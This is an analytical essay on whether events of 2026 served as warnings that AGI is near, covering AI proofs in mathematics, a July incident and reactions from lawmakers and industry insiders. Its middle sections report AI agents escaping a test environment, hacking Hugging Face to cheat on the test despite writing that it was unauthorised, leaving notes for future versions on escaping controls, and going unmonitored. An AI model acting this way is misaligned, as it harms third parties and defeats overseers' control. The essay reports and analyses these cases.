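The result of 5 October concerns the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The obvious method is to check, for every pair, whether the list contains the number that would cancel it out, which takes roughly n² steps. Despite decades of work, nobody had found a fundamentally better method, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could bring the exponent below 2. A related hypothesis was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points needs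 about n³ steps.

Computer scientists had good reasons to believe these hypotheses. They had shown that many problems were linked, so that a faster method for one would give a faster method for others. Since nobody could speed up any of them, each failure looked like evidence that the rest were hard too. Both hypotheses led to one question about finding triangles in sparse networks, which many regarded as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. The most promising tool, fast matrix multiplication, seemed wasteful because it fills in every entry of a large table of numbers, and the triangle problem needs only a few of them.

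*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) explains how Claude got round this. Claude started from a method of multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, worked out which steps contributed only to unwanted entries, and left them out. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other methods and failed. Researchers had already built links between problems to show that they were hard, and through these links the faster solution to the triangle problem also gave faster solutions to 3SUM, shortest paths and many others.

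The exponents fell from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, that would save about 1% of the steps even if the new method had no extra overhead, so nobody will use it in practice. The result matters because it showed that a barrier experts had believed in does not exist. The main ingredient had been in print for 44 years, so the experts' failure to see a way forward was a poor guide to whether there was one, as Yudkowsky had argued it generally is.

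### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and it became the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a version of it for beginners. Suppose each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, independently of the others. Under the hypothesis, the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number expected from these chances by not much more than the square root of n. Up to a million, the expected number is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498. The difference is 129, well below the square root of a million, which is 1,000. Checking more cases could never prove that the pattern always holds.

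Almost nobody expected a proof so soon. In October the Fields medallist Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would find one together in about 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Metaculus forecasters were predicting 2035 just before the announcement, and a date in the 2040s as recently as July. Many of them don't update their forecasts often, so informed observers probably expected a proof a little earlier than these dates. Claude, when asked, had put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%.

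According to Alpöge's timeline, the proof was finished on 16 November, four days before he announced it. During those four days, people outside Anthropic were forecasting an event that had already happened. They were even further behind than the physicists outside Fermi's project had been.

The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean code, far too long for anyone to read. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT lists the checks he ran on the day of the announcement, including one by an independently written program that accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's library of mathematics certified the result. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), they had confirmed that the statement was the real Riemann hypothesis, that the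 code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that several separate checkers accepted the proof. Within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Alpöge, a number theorist, chose the approach and directed the early work. He wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

### The flood of papers in the 2017 essay

In Yudkowsky's invented story, a flood of papers appears on arXiv, the website where researchers post work before publication. AI masters one deep and frightening mental task after another at an increasing pace, until even people who consider themselves sober sceptics suggest that AGI may be only 15 years away.

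The autumn of 2026 resembles this more closely than anything earlier. The number of results went from one in May to ten in August, more than a hundred by late September and 372 in a single day in October. Aaronson, who in 2023 was still asking someone to define an alarm, is a good example of an unnerved sceptic. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues dismissed fears of an AI takeover by saying that there would be plenty of warning. They said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved great mathematical problems, even the ones with million-dollar prizes. He now thinks that these things have happened, and that he was wrong and Yudkowsky right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes.

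He also scorns people who say "wake me up when" AI does some particular thing and then, once it has, pick something else. He suggests instead imagining the news sent back twenty years and asking whether it would have looked like the start of an AI takeoff. This relies on his memory of what sceptics used to say, but he was one of them, and what he remembers counts against him.

In 2026, contrary to Yudkowsky's story, AI systems wrote many of the papers. He had imagined human researchers reporting what their systems had learned to do, while sceptics pointed out that no AI was writing papers in computer science. The companies also published most of the papers on their own pages or on the code-sharing site GitHub, not on arXiv.

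The story also made the sceptics too timid. People could respectably say "ten years" by the end of 2023, long before this flood, and in November 2026 Aaronson was hearing far shorter estimates. He wrote that many of the smartest people he knew expected AI to start improving itself, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months.

The total number of papers on arXiv is a poor measure of AI's progress in mathematics. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, but moderators complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", and from October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Times Higher Education reported that October still set a record, with 42,152 submissions. Much of this growth comes from people using AI to write more papers rather than from AI solving deeper problems. Even if OpenAI had put all 372 of its results on arXiv, they would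 have made up less than 1% of October's total.

### How mathematicians responded

Proofs and Prompts, a blog run by mathematicians, collected first impressions of the October release in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find that the model had used a favourite trick of his in two completely unrelated proofs.

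Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for most of her career. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes her messages from the night of the release. She found the proof so badly written that she needed an AI's help to follow it, and she called its central construction "alien craziness". But she thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from it.

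Some mathematicians objected to the release itself. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI and said that mathematicians had not asked for this work. Aaronson replied that anyone is free to try to solve an open problem, and that protecting mathematicians' careers is no reason for the public to want fewer problems solved. Later in October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to plan a response. *Recommendations from the Harvard CMSA summit on Math and AI* (2026) lists their working groups, which covered evaluating and publishing research, building open-source tools and working with AI companies.

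Others stayed calm. In September, Shalit (2026) argued in *What's not new* that AI had only made old worries harder to ignore. He wrote that hardly anyone had ever cared about a typical pure mathematician's work, and that he had gone through his own existential crisis decades earlier.

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), a survey by three MIT graduate students, provides the best evidence about younger mathematicians. It drew 268 anonymous responses from graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. About 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. According to DeepTech, more than three quarters said the speed of AI was reducing their motivation, and over half of those who used AI in their research did not like using it. About 17% nevertheless paid $200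 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription, many because they feared falling behind.

The survey probably overstates the gloom in one way, because it spread from person to person and worried people are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about AI. But it probably also understates the gloom, because almost all the answers came in before 6 October and so do not reflect the 372 results, let alone the Riemann hypothesis.

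Most of this reaction was about who would have a job in mathematics, who would get credit, and whether anyone would understand the proofs. People can share all of these reasonable concerns and still disagree about whether AGI is near. Even Aaronson, who did draw the larger conclusion, writes that when his wife complained about a leaking pipe and he told her what his friends expected in the next 12 to 18 months, she said they should still fix the leak.

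### Is mathematics a special case?

There is a good argument for not reading too much into these results. An AI learning mathematics can attempt problems millions of times, and a program such as Lean can check each formal attempt almost without error. Few other kinds of work provide feedback this fast and reliable. A company may wait years to find out whether its strategy was sound, and a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. On this view, AI advanced quickly in mathematics for the same reason it did in Go, where the rules determine who has won.

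Stewartson (2026), in *Mathocalypse*, makes a cruder version of the argument. He thinks that swarms of chatbots try endless combinations of existing mathematics until one meets every requirement. They cannot work this way, because a proof with 100 steps and ten options at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system has to be good at choosing what to try. Most of the October results came from one prompt to one AI agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI put the average amount of computing at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

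Moshkovitz's complaint supports the argument better. The model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture did superbly at the part of the job that a computer can check, but it was bad at explaining its proof, which only a reader can judge. Checking also clearly improved reliability. Aaronson noted on 20 November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, though several without one had failed.

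Yudkowsky has replied that the special case is dangerously large. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. That uranium is not weapons-grade, but the same process may be able to produce uranium that is. He adds that nobody can now suspect AI of solving only those famous problems that happen to suit it, because people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for three decades.

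He gives no examples of people doing so, and Etzioni's list included no mathematics. Still, if any theorem could have served as a fire alarm, it was this one. But it did not end the argument, and nine days after the announcement Stewartson still put "solved" in inverted commas.

The reply is strong but not conclusive, because AI research is only partly like mathematics. A computer can measure how fast a program runs or how many errors a model makes, but testing a new way to train a large model can take weeks and a great deal of computing power. Sutherland's checker, by comparison, got through 17 million lines in less than half an hour. Progress in AI research could therefore be slower than it was in mathematics and still be very fast. The special-case argument is a reason to doubt that AI will soon do everything a person can, but a much weaker reason to think that humans will keep doing AI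 research themselves. Several prominent forecasters evidently agree, since they shortened their timelines in November partly because of what had happened in mathematics.

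## The reaction to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

A warning shot, an incident in which AI itself behaves dangerously, is harder to ignore than a new proof, which required no action from anyone outside mathematics. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), some security experts thought governments would act only after a real accident, a "Three Mile Island for AI". The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, did little measurable harm to health but changed how the United States regulated nuclear power.

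A possible fire alarm for AGI came in July 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. Without being told to attack a real company, some of the agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to try to cheat on the test.

The public learned of the attack in two stages. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in and reached some internal data and credentials. The company did not know whose system it was. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) treated the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and called the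 attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". Most of the alarm followed this second announcement, which made the news considerably worse because, until then, the agents might have been working for criminals.

### People who called it a warning shot

Groups that had warned for years about AI escaping human control quickly called the attack a warning shot. The Future of Life Institute titled its newsletter *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026), and Common Dreams quoted the researcher Theo Bearman calling the attack "a quintessential warning shot". Zvi Mowshowitz gave his commentary on the week's politics, *AI #179 Part 2*, the subtitle "Hearing The Fire Alarm". The law professor Kate Klonick reports in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026) that Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, renewed his call for an international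 ban.

People outside these groups were also alarmed by the attack. Sean Cassidy, who heads information security at the financial technology company Plaid, called it the most important day in his field. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, described the attack as a "warning shot" for OpenAI and the world because it showed that capable agents could take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

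The blogger Scott Alexander, who works with the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, gathered many of the early responses in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He was glad that people were worried but baffled that they were surprised. Sam Altman said that this was the first security incident he felt "viscerally", although he had been reading about such dangers for more than a decade. Alexander concluded that most people will not accept that an obvious problem is coming until it arrives, but he took some comfort that they do at least pay attention then.

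Alexander also criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for being reassured by how little harm the attack did. He compares this to hearing that a hurricane is coming, feeling light rain from its outermost cloud, and deciding that the storm won't be so bad. The comparison works for hacking, because everyone knows how much damage a hacker can do and AI keeps getting better at it. It works less well for the larger disasters Alexander fears, because an AI takeover, unlike a hurricane, has never happened.

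Some people in Alexander's collection were worried about AI but wary of claiming too much. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models any alignment training. If so, the attack could not show that such training fails, and he feared that people who claimed otherwise would "look foolish when more evidence comes out". Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave OpenAI credit for running risky tests at all. A company has to lower its models' safeguards at times to find out what the models can do.

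### People who blamed poor security

Many security specialists focused more on the people who had failed to contain the agents. Klonick cites Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who thought that OpenAI had failed to contain its models after switching off their safeguards. She also cites Jake Williams of IANS Research, who said that a company whose model escapes has admitted to building its test environment badly, and asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that experts told TechCrunch the agents might not have got out without a weakness in the test's security.

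Klonick took much the same view. She argued that OpenAI was an ordinary firm that had cut corners, and that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". She wanted Congress to require incident reports, independent audits of how companies test their models, and compensation for outsiders who are harmed.

OpenAI's August account supports much of this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimated that the system's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

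But weak security explains only how the agents got out, not why many of them went on to attack another company. According to the August account, some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then did it anyway, while others refused to join in. The agents also had to find flaws that nobody knew about, so security was not simply absent. The attack was both a security failure and a case of AI pursuing a goal in ways its makers did not want. People who insisted that it was only one of these usually had a professional interest in that explanation.

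### People who called it hype

In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the technology journalist Casey Newton argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. He had posted on Bluesky about a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's controls. Newton thought this should have been a "red-alert moment" for regulation. Instead, he received a great many abusive replies, whose arguments he sorted into a few types.

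One reaction was that the story was a marketing pitch by a company that needed investors. Newton called this ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, had failed to notice for days while they hacked a partner, and had ended up dealing with law enforcement. Alexander adds that a company would be unlikely to invent an incident that made it stop training models.

Another argument was that software has no intentions, so there was nothing to fear. Newton replied that a company can be responsible for what its models do and still not fully control them. Some people said the models were only imitating the hacker stories in their training data. Newton answered that this would make matters worse, since the world has plenty of such stories. He added that a company whose data is being stolen won't much care whether the software stealing it is sentient.

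Newton's answers are good, but his evidence that few people took the attack seriously is weak. It consists mostly of replies on Bluesky, which he describes as hostile to unpopular views. Days before his column appeared, two members of Congress had introduced a bill that cited the attack. Within about a day of the column, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development. Newton also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor.

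Klonick makes a subtler version of the charge and does not think OpenAI staged anything. She uses the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. She thought OpenAI's apology doubled as an advertisement shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public, because it described models so capable and determined that they fought their way out, when it could have described a badly built test.

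Hugging Face also had a commercial interest in how people interpreted the attack. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "mind-blowing" and presented it as proof that defenders need AI models that anyone can download and run. His staff had used a Chinese model to investigate because American companies' models refused to help. Alexander points out that the Chinese model only helped the staff work out what had happened after the agents had taken what they were looking for, and did not help fight off the attack.

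### OpenAI's own red line

OpenAI's safety policy already contained a small fire alarm. It classed a model as a "critical" risk if the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. OpenAI committed to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. This is close to Katja Grace's 2021 recommendation to choose a threshold in advance and agree on a response.

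Safety experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) thought the models might have crossed this line. Newton asked OpenAI whether they had, and got no answer. The company told Fortune it was carrying out a thorough review. The policy left room for argument because it did not say how many systems count as "many", and because OpenAI, which stood to lose from stopping, decided whether the line had been crossed.

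Even so, OpenAI's response resembled what it had promised. It withdrew the model that had led the attack and paused an important stage of training for the models it planned to release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to tests like the one in July, and told staff who receive the most serious alerts to stop the flagged activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

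Most of this rests on OpenAI's own account, and Alexander promised to admit he was wrong if the company had needed to rearrange its computers anyway. Still, OpenAI paused after its own models attacked Hugging Face, whereas no major laboratory would pause in 2023 when more than 30,000 people asked. This counts against Yudkowsky's law of continued failure, which predicts that a company that missed the signs in May would not learn much from the attack in July either.

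### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress has been slower. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the attack as proof that the danger is "no longer theoretical". It also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement.

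The bill would make large AI companies keep the ability to cut off access to their most powerful systems or shut them down. The companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a response, up to a complete shutdown. A company that defied the order could be fined $20 million a day. Mowshowitz thought the idea obviously good but pointed out that a large company could afford the fine if the alternative was to stop selling its model.

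The attack did not inspire the bill. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies knew about the break-in. This probably explains why the bill fits the attack so badly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a reportable incident as one that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left it. But the bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that excludes both models OpenAI named, because it had never released the one that led the attack, and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was too new to have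 earned anything the year before.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat with a rival bill on AI oversight, said that the attack could be the first in a series of escalating accidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called Altman in for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. But when reporters asked Altman a few days earlier whether the attack was coming up in his meetings in Washington, he answered "not really".

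Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents, and Rep. Ted Lieu argued that these made his AI kill switch bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, prepared another kill switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of their AI bills to advance. Lieu's bill was still in a House committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January.

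### Whether people have to make a warning shot

Some people who worry about AI argued that summer that a warning shot is a social construct, in that people decide what an incident means. On this view, an incident will lead to controls on AI that escapes its makers only if somebody has already explained that danger to the people in charge. Otherwise they will treat the incident as a hacking problem and pass a law about hacking instead.

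Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* supports part of this with a list of earlier incidents that might have caused alarm but mostly didn't.

| Date | Incident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports that Chinese state hackers used Claude for 80–90% of the work in several attacks | Front-page news, then one congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing |
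| December 2025 to February 2026 | A hacker uses Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and steals hundreds of millions of records | Little coverage |
| April 2026 | Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview left a test environment and posted on public web pages unasked | Little notice, since the details were deep in a 244-page document |
| July 2026 | A security firm describes the first known ransomware attacker to be automated from start to finish | Coverage in a few specialist outlets |

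The Mexican attack did far more damage than the one on Hugging Face, so the amount of harm does not explain which incidents people notice. Digital Spirits suggests that the July attack succeeded as a warning partly because it made a good story and partly because OpenAI, which had the authority to say so, told everyone that it mattered. Hugging Face's announcement five days earlier had drawn less attention. But comparing the two announcements does not isolate the effect of OpenAI's authority, because OpenAI also disclosed the most frightening fact, that the agents had been acting for nobody. The July attack was also new in that no person was in charge, as one had been in the Mexican case.

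The reactions fit the theory fairly well. Miotti and the Future of Life Institute, who had been predicting loss of control, saw the attack as an example of it. Security specialists saw a badly guarded test, and Delangue saw an argument for the kind of AI his company hosts. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) focused on the danger to hospitals, banks and public utilities, as the theory predicts for people who think mainly about hacking. Lieu and Moran had their bill ready because somebody had already persuaded them that AI might need an off switch.

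Yet an explanation given in advance seems to prepare people for a warning shot only if they trust whoever gives it, and even then they may not act until the warning shot comes. Klonick knew the arguments about extinction well, and so, presumably, did many of the people who mocked Newton. They distrusted those arguments because they came from companies selling AI, and the attack only confirmed their suspicions. Altman had known the arguments for longer than almost anyone, but by his own account he felt their force only when something happened.

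After OpenAI stopped training models and described its own mistakes at length, it was much harder to claim that the attack was a stunt. Blaming one careless laboratory also became harder once other companies made their own disclosures, which began when OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its records.

A warning can also lose its force because companies respond to it. Longer Ramblings' *We have been warned* suggests that developers may temporarily patch the problem without solving it, and that people may then forget a fairly harmless attack before the problem returns.

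### Dangerous AI and imminent AGI

The attack does not contradict Prediction 1. It convinced many people that AI agents can be dangerous, but hardly anyone argued from it that AGI was near, and there are good reasons why it couldn't support that argument.

How often AI causes incidents depends on both what it can do and how well people guard it. After the attack, OpenAI measured how readily its models would attack computer systems during the same kind of test, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. The models were just as capable as before, so a count of incidents would be a very poor measure of how close they were to AGI. An AGI might cause no incidents if its makers guarded it well or if it had reasons to behave until it was ready.

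Hacking is also only one skill, and like mathematics it gives quick and clear feedback. Success at it does not show that an agent could run a business or raise a child. The attack is still some evidence of general ability, because the agents kept going for days and organised themselves into teams without being asked. In Yudkowsky's terms, it is fairly thick smoke. Scott Aaronson took it as more than that, but he was also drawing on the evidence from mathematics.

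The attack did more to undermine Prediction 2, that people will never be able to call AGI imminent and act on it without fear of looking foolish. By August, politicians of both parties and the company responsible were all describing AI that escapes human control as a real problem, and nobody prominent laughed at them as reporters had laughed at Yudkowsky's warning in 2023. But they were mostly calling AI dangerous, which by then was easier than calling AGI imminent. The fear of looking foolish persisted among those who went further. Shlegeris was addressing people who already believed that AI might escape human control, and he still felt he had to warn them about looking foolish.

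## Warnings from AI company staff and leaders in autumn 2026, and the response

In the summer of 2026, people still found it easier to call AI dangerous than to say AGI was close. In September, researchers and executives at the leading AI companies publicly said both, and several chief executives asked for a slowdown. These statements are the strongest candidate for a fire alarm for AGI before December 2026.

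### The July letter

The warnings began on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading AI companies wrote that their industry could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

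The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison found 1,324 a few days later. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Senior people signed more readily than these shares suggest, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

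Most of the famous signatories of the 2023 pause letter were outsiders telling the companies to stop. Employees needed little courage to sign the new letter, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the letter clause by clause and found it evasive. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of tests and hack companies, while many signatories meant machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, but thought this was right because it attracted so many important signatories. Among them, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while his colleague Dean Ball said he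 did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. As with the extinction statement of 2023, readers could not tell from a signature what the signatory believed.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call

In early September Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) was struck that industry leaders were coming to agree on this. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that at about the same time OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, were openly talking about the arrival of AGI.

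On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

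Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Samuel Marks, who leads one of its oversight teams, both replied that Coxon was right. Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. The table gives their estimates as reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). It also includes one from Amodei's essay of 12 September and one that Buck Shlegeris, who does not work for an AI company, gave in November.

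| Person | What might happen | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | AI kills everyone (his account of what AI developers believe) | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Samuel Marks | Extinction, or something about as bad | Possibly in the next few years | None given |
| Dario Amodei | AI agents take over the whole internet | Possible in 6 to 12 months | None given |
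| Buck Shlegeris | Misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | Within a year | About 20% |

These claims are about different events, and none gives a date for AGI. VandeHei and Allen called the researchers' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but reported them because the researchers had seen models that the public had not, and because dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly frightened over the previous months.

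In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind, both of which outsiders could examine. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in the Hugging Face attack, a group of agents had worked together with fanatical devotion on something nobody had asked for. He thought a more capable group with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

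He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees so that they could check the companies' safety promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with legal help from their governments. Lastly, the democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Elon Musk said within a day that they agreed with him, and Axios later reported that Demis Hassabis did too. Altman added that progress would still be rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be".

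Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He said the models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents, so nobody would have known what to do with the time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei had begun safety work by 2016, so he had not put it off in the way Yudkowsky criticised. But he did wait for a sign before supporting a slowdown, and he recognised it when it came. Yudkowsky could still argue that he recognised it late, since Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment but estimated that the first catastrophe could be possible in six months.

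### The heads of the companies

Prediction 4 was that heads of major AI research groups would still be publicly dismissing the danger when AGI was nearly complete. If AGI is now close, this prediction has failed. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all asked for a slowdown, and so has Musk, who owns xAI. This goes further than the one-sentence statement about priorities that the first three signed in 2023, because a slowdown would require them to give something up.

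Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is the exception. Commenting on the July letter, he said he was surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom", according to Semafor. In September he opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Meta's chief scientist, however, had signed the letter. If AGI turns out to be fifteen years away, the prediction remains untested, because it was about the period just before AGI.

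### How a preference cascade works

Researchers had resigned with warnings like Coxon's before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this one spread when so many others had not. A few days after the resignation, Mowshowitz argued that a preference cascade had already been under way, as people finally admitted that they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon had greatly accelerated it.

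In a preference cascade, people who have been hiding an opinion reveal it one after another. Each person has a threshold, which is how many others must speak up before they will. The economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the participants.

Suppose ten researchers all privately believe AI could kill everyone. Two of them, A and B, would say so once one other person had. Each of the rest would need between two and nine others to speak first. Nobody is willing to go first, so all ten stay silent and an outsider concludes that they are calm. Then A resigns and no longer cares whether anyone else has spoken.

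| Who speaks next | Others they need to hear first | Total who have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (it was 1 before A resigned) | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D and E | 3 | 5 |
| F | 5 | 6 |
| G and H | 6 | 8 |
| I | 8 | 9 |
| J | 9 | 10 |

All ten have now spoken, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. If C had needed three others to speak first instead of two, the cascade would have stopped after B. Two groups with the same private beliefs and almost the same thresholds can therefore end up with ten speakers or two, and outsiders could not tell the groups apart beforehand.

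This is a problem for Yudkowsky's confidence in Prediction 2, that people would never be able to call AGI imminent and act on it without fear of looking foolish. He thought people were hiding their worry because others were hiding theirs. Such a silence can last for decades or end in a week, so by his own explanation he should have expressed less certainty.

Several facts support Mowshowitz. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, and a cascade requires this kind of gap between private and public views to start. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine experts' warnings within two days, and credits Coxon with prompting people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to speak. The belief was also not new. Nolan points to a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher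 gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad from AI, and 10% when asked about losing control of it. Those researchers answered anonymously and without Hubinger's ten-year limit, whereas Hubinger gave a similar number under his own name while working for the company.

A cascade cannot be the whole explanation, because some people had changed their minds. Amodei gave his reasons for doing so. Paul Christiano, who formerly led safety work at the US government's AI testing centre, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

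People may also join a cascade without holding the opinion. According to Amodei, job candidates say they chose Anthropic for its good practices, and in December Mowshowitz suspected that some of them say this to fit in. At a company where concern about extinction is normal, an employee who posts about it may be brave or conforming, and readers cannot tell which. The number of people who spoke up in September is therefore weaker evidence of danger than the same number of independent judgements would be.

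### Whether people still feared looking foolish

Calling AGI imminent had stopped being embarrassing inside the industry. It may even have helped Huang's business, since he sells the chips that AI companies use. The harder part of Prediction 2 is acting on the belief. Coxon did so by leaving Anthropic, and he told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026).

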